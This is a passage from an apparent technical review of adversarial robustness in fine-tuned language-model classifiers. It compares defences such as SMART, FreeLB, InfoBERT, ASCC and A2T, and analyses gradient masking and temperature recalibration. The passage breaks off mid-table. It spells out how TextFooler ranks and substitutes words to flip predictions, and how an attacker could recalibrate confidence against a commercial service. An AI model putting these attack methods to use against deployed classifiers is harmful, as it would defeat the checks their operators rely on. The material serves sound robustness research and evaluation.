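| Replacements from a knowledge base | 49.8 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| Combined word-level attack | 55.9 | 52.2 | 61.4 |
| Changed sentence structure | 50.5 | 50.8 | 55.3 |
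| Irrelevant additions, such as web links | 41.9 | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| Templates testing negation and the order of events | 37.8 | 66.9 | 39.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | 28.4 | 23.7 | 28.4 |
| Human-written entailment examples (ANLI) | 16.6 | 29.0 | 15.5 |
| Distracting sentences for question answering | 35.1 | 64.9 | 31.6 |

SMART appears to help with word substitutions and changed sentence structure but not with the last four types, though this difference may come largely from one task, RTE. RTE is one of the five tasks averaged in each of the first six scores, and it isn't included in any of the last four. If SMART's 25-point gain on RTE were the same for every attack, it would add five points to each of the first six averages, which is most or all of the gain on every row except the knowledge-base replacements. Checking this would require scores for each combination of task and attack, which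 the published results don't include.

FreeLB's largest gains need similar caution. There are only 57 test examples with distracting sentences, and all have the correct label "not answered", so a model that chose this label more often would do better on them. FreeLB also scores lower than standard fine-tuning on four of the five word-level attacks, although it gained on word substitutions in *InfoBERT* and on SST-2 in Kim and colleagues' benchmark.

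### Examples that people write to fool a model

ANLI tests entailment with examples written by people over three rounds. In each round, annotators write sentences that fool the current model. Between rounds, researchers train a stronger model on a larger dataset that includes these sentences. The examples are harder to dismiss than automatic substitutions because people write them as normal sentences.

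Jiang and colleagues tested SMART's robustness on ANLI. The table below shows their main result alongside scores for other methods from Wang and colleagues' *InfoBERT*. Every model is RoBERTa-large, trained on ANLI's training set and three other entailment datasets.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Overall test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 |
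| FreeLB | 73.3 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| InfoBERT | 73.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.3 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 75.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 58.3 |

SMART's gain over standard fine-tuning is 3.4 points in this table, although Jiang and colleagues report 7.4. Even 3.4 is probably too high. Weighting the three round scores by their numbers of test examples (1,000, 1,000 and 1,200) reproduces the overall score for every other method, but gives 55.0 rather than 53.7 for standard fine-tuning. That would reduce SMART's gain to 2.1 points. Almost all of the gain comes from round 3, and SMART does slightly worse than standard fine-tuning in round 1. When Jiang and colleagues trained only on ANLI, SMART scored 56.9 on the test set and standard fine-tuning 51.9, a difference of 5.0 points. They report 5.2 because they compare SMART's development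 score with the baseline's test score.

InfoBERT adds two terms to the training objective, based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first penalises the information that each word's embedding carries about the word, which is meant to discard detail an attacker could exploit. If the embedding layer is deterministic, as the paper's theorems assume, and gives different words different vectors, this information can't fall, so training can lower only the method's estimate of it.

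InfoBERT's second term ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each embedding. Words with very large gradients are easy to attack, and those with very small ones, such as punctuation, contribute little. InfoBERT therefore selects words in between, such as those ranked between 50% and 80%, and trains the sentence representation to share more information with them.

InfoBERT with FreeLB has the highest score in the table, but the ranking of the methods is uncertain. Each overall score has a standard error of about 0.9 points with 3,200 examples, and Wang and colleagues copied the SMART and ALUM scores from the original papers instead of running those methods themselves.

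The table shows a favourable case, because all the models had trained on examples that annotators wrote in the same way as the test examples. When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary entailment data only, standard RoBERTa scored 33.2% on ANLI's test set, FreeLB 34.4% and InfoBERT 36.2% with or without FreeLB. Random guessing among the three labels gives about 33%. That comparison omits SMART, but Kim and colleagues' SMART model, trained only on MNLI, averaged 34.5%. None of these methods gives much protection against human-written examples unless the training data contain similar ones.

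Adversarial SQuAD is a less demanding test. It adds a sentence to the passage that shares words with the question and looks like an answer but isn't one. The harder version lowers RoBERTa's F1 score from 93.5 to 72.9 after standard fine-tuning. FreeLB raises the score to 76.3, and InfoBERT without FreeLB raises it to 78.5. Both recover some of the loss without training on such sentences, but most of it remains.

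### Text from a different source

In distribution shift, the task stays the same but the text comes from a different source, with no attacker involved, as when a classifier trained on film reviews has to judge restaurant reviews. MNLI's "mismatched" development set is a mild test of this, since it contains types of text that don't occur in the training data. With BERT-base, SMART raised accuracy on this set by 1.6 points, from 84.4% to 86.0%, compared with 1.1 points on the matched set. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that SMART reduces the problem of domain shift. The extra half a point is small for about 10,000 examples, but SMART's advantage did at least carry over to the new types of text.

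Kim and colleagues' seven shifted datasets for the MNLI models are further from the training data. Most of the loss from R3F and SMART relative to standard fine-tuning comes from one of them, QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers, a format the models never trained on. Standard fine-tuning reaches 60.4% on this two-way choice, R3F 56.5% and SMART 54.0%. On the other six datasets, standard fine-tuning averages 65.0, R3F 64.7 and SMART 64.8. FreeLB averages 66.6 on those six, with its largest gain on HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly infers entailment because two sentences share words.

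A more revealing test of the SST-2 models uses reviews that people edited just enough to reverse the sentiment. The model should change its prediction after these small edits, but a smoothness penalty trains it to keep its predictions steady. Accuracy on the edited reviews is 91.8% with standard fine-tuning, 91.3% with FreeLB, 91.0% with R3F and 90.5% with SMART. The models trained with a penalty may have become too insensitive to small changes. However, linear probing has no such penalty and scores only 90.0%, so the penalty can't be the only possible cause of lower accuracy.

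Another kind of shift matters to developers who specialise a general model but want it to keep its original abilities. Grosso, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models*, adapted a translation model for 100 languages to English–French medical text. With SMART's penalty and frozen embeddings, the model gained 10.0 BLEU points on medical text and lost at most 0.5 on general text in other language pairs. Without the penalty, frozen embeddings and a small learning rate raised the medical score by more than 9 points and lowered scores on most other pairs by 0.2 or less, so the penalty can't have contributed much.

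### Does the model's confidence match its accuracy?

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To calculate the expected calibration error, we group predictions by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$. If a model reports 95% confidence on 100 sentences and gets 85 right, that group has a gap of 10 points.

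In the overall averages, all three methods have a lower calibration error than standard fine-tuning. The SST-2 results show a different pattern when separated by type of text.

| Method | Clean and shifted text (6 sets) | Adversarial text (5 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| FreeLB | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| SMART | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| R3F | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Linear probing first | 3.5 | 4.7 |

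SMART and R3F improve calibration on adversarial text but worsen it on ordinary text. The TextFooler examples aimed at RoBERTa again strongly affect the overall averages. On these examples, standard fine-tuning has a calibration error of 19.7, compared with 6.5 for SMART and 6.8 for R3F. Without them, the overall averages are 5.8 for standard fine-tuning, 6.3 for SMART and 5.7 for R3F.

A general fall in confidence would explain most of this. Lower confidence improves calibration when a model is often wrong, but can make it underconfident when it is nearly always right. The MNLI results fit this explanation. On ANLI, SMART reduces the calibration error from 21.6 to 13.1, although it raises accuracy by less than two points. On the TextFooler sets, where accuracy rises by seven points, the error grows from 6.5 to 11.0. Lower confidence can also misdirect an attack that uses confidence as a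 guide, which affects how we interpret attack results.

### Text that doesn't belong to the task

A sentiment classifier will label a news report or an image caption "positive" or "negative" even if neither fits. A developer can reject such inputs if the model's confidence is lower on them than on film reviews. Kim and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that the model's confidence is higher on a random sentence from SST-2, a film-review dataset, than on a random outside text. A score of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is no better than chance.

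On SST-2, SMART raises the score from 86.7 to 90.9, FreeLB to 89.8 and R3F to 88.5. SMART gains most on image captions (84.9 to 94.3) and does not improve on newsgroup posts. The scores for standard fine-tuning have a standard deviation of 3.6 across only three seeds, so R3F's gain could easily be chance, and even SMART's is uncertain. On MNLI, FreeLB gains about one point, while SMART and R3F score slightly below standard fine-tuning. SMART does worst there on question pairs from QQP, where its score falls from 84.1 to 80.0.

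## Why do models trained this way still fail when an attacker changes words?

SMART, R3F and FreeLB train a model to withstand small changes spread over every token in a sentence. A word-substitution attack makes large changes to only a few tokens. A model can therefore give the same answer under the small changes it was trained on and still change its answer when an attacker replaces one word.

### How far away is a synonym?

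With BERT-base's 768 numbers per token, SMART's published radius of $10^{-5}$ limits how far a token can move in $L_2$ distance to

$$\sqrt{768}\times 10^{-5} \approx 2.8\times 10^{-4}.$$

The distance between two word vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is their cosine similarity (1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular). TextFooler accepts a substitute only if its similarity to the original word is at least 0.7, measured in a separate set of word vectors built for finding synonyms. If BERT's own vectors for "good" and "fine" had length 1 and a similarity of 0.7, they would be 0.77 apart, about 2,800 times the maximum size of SMART's perturbation.

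Measured distances between synonyms in BERT's embedding table would make this comparison exact, but the conclusion hardly depends on them. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.99, two word vectors of length 1 would be 0.14 apart, which is 500 times farther than SMART can move an embedding. They would need a similarity above 0.9999999 to fit inside the ball. At the same similarity, longer vectors would be proportionally farther apart.

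FreeLB uses larger balls, with radii of 0.15 to 0.6 on GLUE, but the radius limits the total perturbation across the whole input. A perturbation of length 0.6 moves each token by only 0.095 if it is spread evenly over 40 tokens, and even if it is all applied to one token, it is less than the 0.77 in the example.

Enlarging the ball creates a different problem, because a ball extends equally in every direction. In the film-review model that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained without a penalty, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". A ball around "good" that reached the tenth-nearest word would also contain "bad", and training would push the model to treat the two alike.

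The released SMART code, by contrast, produces perturbations long enough to reach a synonym, with a length of roughly 8 per token. But their direction is nearly random, so they typically move the token only about 0.3 towards or away from any particular word.

### How TextFooler chooses its changes

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a two-stage attack for someone who can't see inside the model but can submit texts and read the predicted label and its confidence.

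The first stage ranks the words by importance. TextFooler deletes each word $w$ in turn and records how much the model's confidence in the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_y(X) - F_y(X \text{ without } w).$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The acting was good" a probability of 0.90 for "positive". If deleting "good" lowers this to 0.55 and deleting "acting" lowers it to 0.88, their scores are 0.35 and 0.02, and the attack starts with "good". It skips function words such as "the", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. (When a deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label.)

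The second stage replaces words in order of importance. For each one, TextFooler does the following.

1. Collect up to 50 words with a similarity of at least 0.7.
2. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the text, and discard it if a separate sentence encoder judges that the meaning has changed too much.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, choose the one that best preserves the meaning and stop.
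5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label, and go on to the next word.

The attack therefore changes the words the model is most sensitive to, and only as many as it takes to change the prediction. On IMDB, it cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in an average review of 215 words. On Rotten Tomatoes, where the average text has 20 words, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with three or four changes.

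### Live attacks under common rules

Earlier papers tested their defences against attacks that used different synonym lists and limits, so their results are hard to compare. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran the same attacks on BERT models trained with ten published defences and a new one of their own. Each attack searched for mistakes in the model being tested, whereas most results in the previous section came from saved examples.

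They limited the attacker in four ways. A sentence encoder had to score the altered text at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. Each word had at most 50 possible substitutes. The attacker could change at most 30% of the words in a text from AG News, a news-classification dataset, and 10% in one from IMDB, whose texts are much longer. The number of queries to the model could not exceed 50 times the length of the text. The defender could not see the attacker's synonym list.

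The table shows TextFooler results on 1,000 test texts per dataset. "Attacked" is accuracy under attack, and "queries" is the average number of times the attack called the model.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | AG News, queries | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | IMDB, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.5 | 19.1 | 317 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 488 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 354 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 578 |
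| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 382 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 605 |
| Token-aware training | 94.8 | 31.0 | 383 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 606 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 370 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 542 |
| Training on attacked copies | 94.4 | 38.6 | 405 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 837 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 350 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 1,702 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 583 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 1,493 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 419 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 1,026 |

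SAFER averages the model's predictions over many copies of the text with words randomly swapped for synonyms, and RanMASK does the same with words randomly hidden. FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' variant of FreeLB.

FreeLB raises accuracy under attack by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB, with slightly higher clean accuracy. These gains are far larger than the sampling error of about 1.5 points. But the attack still succeeds on about two thirds of the texts FreeLB would otherwise classify correctly. It needs 605 queries instead of 488, but this gives little protection because an automated attacker can easily send the extra queries. The benchmark doesn't include SMART or R3F, so the FreeLB results are the closest available evidence of how they would perform.

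### What longer searches and larger radii changed

FreeLB++ removes the limit on perturbation size and takes many more ascent steps, 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Li and colleagues also varied the radius for FreeLB and PGD on AG News, again attacking with TextFooler.

| Radius | PGD, clean | PGD, attacked | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 95.4 | 30.5 |
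| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 95.5 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |
| No limit | 95.2 | 45.2 | 94.9 | 45.8 |

Accuracy under attack rises steeply with the radius, while clean accuracy barely changes. The last two rows are identical, presumably because the ascent steps in these runs were too few and too short for the perturbation to reach a size of 1. As the number of steps grew, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps for both methods, while accuracy under attack peaked at 10 steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB before falling. Li and colleagues suggest that very long searches produce embeddings too unlike the original text to be useful for training.

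Li and colleagues describe 0.01 as a typical radius for FreeLB, but Zhu and colleagues, who designed it, used at least 0.15 on GLUE. FreeLB's 31.6% in the main comparison is close to its 30.5% at a radius of 0.01, so that comparison may understate FreeLB's robustness at the radii its designers used. The earlier methods mostly came with settings chosen for clean accuracy, whereas Li and colleagues explored how the number of steps affected robustness before presenting FreeLB++. PGD's jump from 21.8% to 45.2% suggests that some rivals would also have improved with settings chosen for robustness.

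The gain also depends on the attack. BERT-Attack replaces words with ones that BERT predicts from the context. Under this attack, accuracy on AG News was 43.9% for FreeLB and 41.8% for FreeLB++. On IMDB, FreeLB++ did much better, with 39.9% against 21.7% for FreeLB.

With its extra steps, FreeLB++ uses about 30 times as much computation as standard fine-tuning on AG News and 10 times as much on IMDB.

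### Confining the perturbation to synonyms

If a ball has the wrong shape, a defender can replace it with a region built from the substitutes themselves. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, use the region that later appeared in the RIFT experiments, known as the convex hull of a word and its permitted substitutes. A perturbed word has the vector

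$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j\, v_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is the vector for the $j$-th option. The training procedure searches for the weights that most change the prediction and applies the same KL penalty as virtual adversarial training.

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the substitutes. In a two-dimensional projection of GloVe word vectors, its area averaged 8.4% of the area of the smallest circle around the same words. The difference is more extreme in the full space, because a word and eight substitutes span at most eight dimensions, while a ball around them extends in all 768. Most of those directions lead to no permitted word.

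Most points in the hull still don't correspond to a word. The method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), therefore penalises the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j w_j\log w_j$, during the search. Equal weights on "good", "great" and "fine" have an entropy of 1.10, and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, so the search favours points close to a single word. With a convolutional network on IMDB, this raised accuracy under PWWS, the synonym attack used in the RIFT experiments, from 61.6% to 75.7%.

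Dong and colleagues also compared the hull with an $L_2$ ball, using the same KL penalty and the best of several radii between 0.1 and 1. They tested both with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly recombines the most damaging ones. Under this attack on IMDB, an LSTM trained with the ball scored 20.1%, and one trained with the hull scored 79.0%. With BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. Because of its ten search steps, each update takes about twelve times as much computation as in standard fine-tuning, by the count of passes used earlier.

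In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020) instead start from random weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over sets of weights that sum to one), then adjust them with a gradient search. At test time, the model averages its predictions over 16 random samples, so each prediction takes about 16 times as much compute.

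Their training region also includes synonyms of synonyms. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", the model samples around "fine" at test time, and the neighbours of "fine" may include "delicate", a word outside the hull for "good". Training on the wider region prepares the model for such samples. Removing the wider region lowered accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDB by 45 points, more than removing any other part of the method.

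On SNLI with BERT, the method raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 19.9% to 61.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points. A simpler baseline, which replaces words with random synonyms in training and averages predictions at test time, reached 72.7% under PWWS but only 27.0% under the genetic attack. This suggests that random substitution can protect against a greedy search like PWWS and still fail against a more thorough one like the genetic attack.

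In all of these experiments, though, the defender and the attacker used the same source of synonyms. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps the defender by testing three methods on AG News with and without access to the attacker's synonym list.

| Method | Clean, separate list | Attacked, separate list | Clean, attacker's list | Attacked, attacker's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 93.8 | 46.6 |
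| Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble | 93.9 | 28.7 | 93.4 | 44.9 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 91.4 | 39.0 |

When the attacker and defender use separate synonym lists, ASCC and the Dirichlet method do slightly worse than FreeLB, which uses no list. The lists were still fairly similar. About 70% of the words on the defender's list also appeared on the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. A hull protects well against the substitutions it contains, but a real attacker can choose others or insert new text.

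### Training on real substitutions

A defender can also attack the model during training and add the altered sentences to the data with their original labels. This is slow with TextFooler, which runs the model once per word just to rank the words. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made it faster with A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which ranks all the words with a single gradient computation and checks similarity of meaning with a smaller encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

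Even so, each review takes six seconds. Yoo and Qi therefore generate altered examples only once per epoch, and only up to 20% of the size of the training set. For IMDB this means 4,000 examples, which would take nearly seven hours per epoch at the measured speed even if every attempt succeeded.

The BERT results show how well the models resist attacks other than the one used in training. The attack columns give the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better.

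| Dataset | A2T's attack, standard | A2T's attack, A2T-trained | TextFooler, standard | TextFooler, A2T-trained | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 | 12.7 | 85.0 | 66.0 | +0.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.9 | 13.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 | +0.2 |
| Yelp | 25.4 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 | +0.3 |
| SNLI | 53.3 | 15.6 | 97.5 | 92.2 | −0.1 |

A2T avoids the large loss of clean accuracy seen with ASCC, but it protects mainly against the attack used in its training. It reduces TextFooler's success substantially only on IMDB. A likely reason is that Yoo and Qi strictly limited the substitutions in their own attack, so TextFooler can choose words that were not used as substitutes in training. Even on IMDB, the protection is much weaker against a new attack than against saved examples. The A2T model correctly classified 94% of the reviews that had fooled the standard model, but a new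 TextFooler attack on it succeeded two times in three.

The quality of the substitutions matters too. When Yoo and Qi took replacements from BERT's predictions instead of a synonym list, clean accuracy on SNLI fell by 2.4 points. They suspect that many of these replacements changed the meaning, so the model trained on wrong labels.

### Can a small ball help indirectly?

Supporters of embedding-space training can reply that it might help even when the substitute word lies outside the ball, either by making the model's output change less beyond the ball's edge or by improving the features the model relies on.

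Suppose the log-odds of "positive" are 2.2, a probability of 0.9, and fall by 4 per unit of distance towards the vector for "fine". If the slope stays constant, swapping in "fine", at a distance of 0.77, lowers the log-odds by 3.1 and changes the prediction. With half the slope, the log-odds fall by only 1.5 and the prediction stays positive. A penalty that acts only near the original word could therefore stop the attack if the slope doesn't increase further away, but the penalties in SMART and R3F don't prevent such an increase.

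Whether a word swap changes the prediction depends on the margin as well as the slope. Halving all the log-odds would halve the slopes and shrink the penalty, but it would also cut the margin from 2.2 to 1.1. The swap would then lower the log-odds by 1.55, so the prediction would still change.

The best evidence for an indirect benefit is FreeLB's result in Li and colleagues' radius experiment. At a radius of 0.01, its perturbations could hardly have come near a synonym, yet accuracy under attack was 11.4 points higher than with standard fine-tuning. PGD gained only 2.7 points at the same radius, so training with small perturbations doesn't reliably have this effect. Even perturbations of length 1 would be much shorter than a typical attack. TextFooler changes nine or ten words in an average AG News text, which gives a total distance of about 2.4 if each swap covers 0.77. The gains at larger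 radii therefore probably come from both wider coverage and some flattening beyond the region that training explored.

Evidence about the features themselves is weaker. Yoo and Qi found that A2T reduced the distance between an original text and its attacked version in the vector that BERT passes to its classification layer. Training can therefore make the representation steadier under substitutions, but A2T trained on substitutions, so the result doesn't show that training with a small ball would do the same. Dong and colleagues' RIFT experiments separated the effect of covering substitutions from the effect of retaining features more clearly. On IMDB under the genetic attack, training BERT on the synonym hull raised accuracy from 38.1% to 74.8%, and adding a term that preserves pre-trained features raised it only to 77.2%. At least in that setting, covering the substitutions mattered far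 more than retaining better features.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes and found much smaller benefits. Under TextFooler, standard fine-tuning scored 17.8%, FreeLB 19.5%, PGD 19.9% and ASCC 15.1%. FreeLB's gain there is no larger than the spread between its own runs. Under PWWS, it gained about four points. The attacks used their default settings rather than Li and colleagues' limits, and the texts were much shorter than IMDB reviews. Either difference could explain why FreeLB gained much less than it did on IMDB.

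## When is the measured robustness an artefact of the test?

TextFooler and similar attacks search for adversarial examples by editing a text and measuring how the model's confidence changes. A defence can raise accuracy under attack by making the predictions harder to change, but it can also do so by making the confidence useless as a guide for the search. In that case the adversarial examples still exist, and a better search will find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, because most attacks on image classifiers follow gradients. Attacks on text often have no access to gradients, but changes in confidence provide much the same information. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that defences of this kind exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

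### How extreme confidence hides the signal

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $l_c$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the largest probability towards 1, and a higher one pushes all the probabilities towards an even split. Dividing every logit by a positive $T$ doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted label is the same at every temperature.

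We return to the sentence "The acting was good", with logits of 2.2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The last row assumes a substitution that changes the prediction.

| Text | Logits | "Positive" at $T=1$ | "Positive" at $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 and 0 | 0.90 | $1 - 3\times10^{-96}$ |
| "acting" deleted | 2.0 and 0 | 0.88 | $1 - 10^{-87}$ |
| "good" deleted | 0.2 and 0 | 0.55 | $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$ |
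| "good" replaced | −0.4 and 0 | 0.40 | $4\times10^{-18}$ |

At a temperature of 1, the attack ranks "good" above "acting", as before. At 0.01, the first three probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer stores them all as exactly 1, because single-precision arithmetic, the default in PyTorch, has no number between 1 and about $1 - 6\times10^{-8}$. Both words then have an importance of zero.

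The substitution in the last row works at either temperature, and an attack that tries it will succeed. But many texts need several changes, and the early ones now produce no visible progress, so the attack has no basis for choosing which to keep.

Extreme underconfidence has a similar effect. If every prediction is within a millionth of 0.5, rounding leaves only a few distinct scores to compare.

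### A threefold gain that recalibration removes

Raina and colleagues found this effect while adapting Danskin's descent direction (DDi) to text. DDi is an adversarial training method from image classification. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes and ran four attacks at their default settings. Besides TextFooler and PWWS, they used BAE, which takes replacement words from BERT's predictions, and DeepWordBug, which adds typos. Where the table has two numbers, the second is the accuracy after the attacker recalibrates the model's confidence.

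| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0 | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| FreeLB | 88.7 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 |
| PGD | 88.2 | 33.7 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| Standard, low temperature at test time | 89.0 | 37.7 → 31.4 | 54.4 → 17.8 | 59.3 → 20.5 | 65.6 → 21.6 |
| Standard, normalised gradient | 88.6 | 33.7 → 32.4 | 47.2 → 18.8 | 53.0 → 21.4 | 59.1 → 21.1 |
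| PGD, normalised gradient | 88.6 | 39.9 → 33.7 | 58.0 → 17.7 | 64.5 → 25.2 | 67.0 → 25.7 |
| DDi | 87.9 | 39.2 → 31.8 | 56.5 → 18.4 | 61.1 → 23.1 | 66.7 → 22.9 |

The fourth row shows this most clearly. It uses the standard model with a lower temperature, which changes none of the predictions, yet accuracy under TextFooler triples. PGD with a normalised gradient scores even higher, at 58.0%, but recalibration lowers this to 17.7%, just below standard training. Clean accuracy barely differs between the rows, so it does not reveal the artefact.

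FreeLB and ordinary PGD don't have this problem. Their gains are small, but recalibration leaves them essentially unchanged.

The cause is that DDi divides the gradient with respect to the model's weights by its length at each update. With this normalisation, standard training produced an average confidence of 99.96%, compared with 97.1% without it. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient only when it exceeds a threshold, had no such effect. A likely reason is that normalisation gives too much influence to examples the model has already learned. When the correct label has a probability of 0.999, the loss gradient with respect to the log-odds is only 0.001 in size, compared with 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. Normalisation makes a batch of easy examples change the weights about as much as a batch of hard ones, so training keeps raising confidence that is already high.

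To check that extreme confidence disrupts the search, Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's rankings of the words in each text for the standard model and the low-temperature copy. The average rank correlation was only 0.29. They attribute this to noisy gradients, but rounding is probably the main cause. On a two-class task, a word's importance depends only on the log-odds after it is deleted. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of these log-odds, so the two rankings would be identical with exact arithmetic.

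Without recalibration, a test can also favour the wrong model. When DDi used 3, 5 and 7 ascent steps to find each perturbation, accuracy under PWWS was 61.1%, 55.5% and 40.1% before recalibration, and 23.1%, 31.1% and 31.2% after it. The 3-step version went from appearing the most robust of the three to being the least.

The size of the illusion depends on the dataset. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News, but only from 5.8% to 16.6% on a set of tweets labelled by emotion.

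The attack settings are unlikely to explain FreeLB's small gain on Rotten Tomatoes. With the same default settings, FreeLB raised DeBERTa's accuracy under attack on AG News by 12.5 points, to 44.1%. Li and colleagues measured the same gain with BERT under stricter limits. The shorter texts in Rotten Tomatoes may matter more, although FreeLB produced no gain on the tweets either.

### How to check for the effect

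The simpler check recalibrates the model on clean data. The evaluator takes a labelled validation set and finds the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood:

$$T_a = \arg\min_T \sum_i -\log p(y_i \mid x_i; T).$$

The attack then runs on a copy of the model whose logits are divided by $T_a$. The evaluator gives the resulting texts to the original model, and they fool it too because both versions assign the same labels. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) likewise notes that, for classifiers that screen a language model's output with a fixed threshold of 0.5, changing the temperature cannot create or remove a label change.

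This check was enough for all the overconfident models but failed on an underconfident one. Raina and colleagues raised the standard model's temperature until its average confidence was 50.00007%. Recalibration should have returned the TextFooler result to 17.8%, but it rose slightly, from 21.0% to 21.9%. They suggest that the right temperature is hard to find because it must lie in the narrow range between 0 and 1.

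A more specific explanation is that the loss is nearly flat. At that confidence the typical log-odds are about $3\times10^{-6}$, so the loss changes by only about $1.4\times10^{-6}$ per unit of temperature. With a learning rate of 0.01, 5,000 steps of plain gradient descent would move the temperature from 1 to about 0.9999, but it needs to be around a millionth. The average confidence after calibration was indeed still 50.00004%. Trying a series of temperatures a factor of ten apart would probably avoid the problem.

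The second check is to set the temperature to the value that makes the attack most successful. Raina and colleagues ran DeepWordBug on validation data and used a one-dimensional search to find the temperature that gave the lowest accuracy. They then used that temperature for all four attacks. This brought the underconfident model's accuracy back down to 17.8% under TextFooler and 20.9% under PWWS.

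Optimising the temperature against the attack is much slower, because each temperature requires a new round of attacks. An attacker doing this on a commercial service would also have to send many similar queries, which the provider might notice. Raina and colleagues recommend calibration on clean data as the minimum for any robustness evaluation. Both checks need the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. If a service returns a rounded probability of 1 for every text, changing the temperature cannot restore the lost information.

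Reusing adversarial examples made for another model is a poor substitute for either check. The DDi model scored 52.5% on texts that TextFooler had altered to fool the standard model, so most of its false robustness would have gone undetected.

### Does training at a high temperature help?

Raina and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the model at a high temperature, dividing the logits by a large constant such as 200. A probability of 0.9 for a label then requires a gap of 440 between the logits instead of 2.2. At test time, they set the temperature back to 1.

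This resembles defensive distillation, an earlier defence for image classifiers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as training one network at a high temperature, then training a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to match the first network's probabilities. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that the logits were too large at a test temperature of 1 for gradients to be useful. Dividing the logits by the training temperature restored the gradients, and the distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one.

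Raina and colleagues leave out the distillation, but their models also have very large logits, so the same suspicion applies. Before recalibration, high-temperature training raised accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes from 18.8% to 56.6%. After recalibration, accuracy was 26.8%, so about 8 of the 38 points gained were real. The real gains were 10 points under PWWS and 14 under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%.

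These models also used gradient normalisation, despite its effect on confidence, because clean accuracy fell to 85.1% without it. The table shows results on other datasets, all with normalisation and after recalibration.

| Dataset | Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
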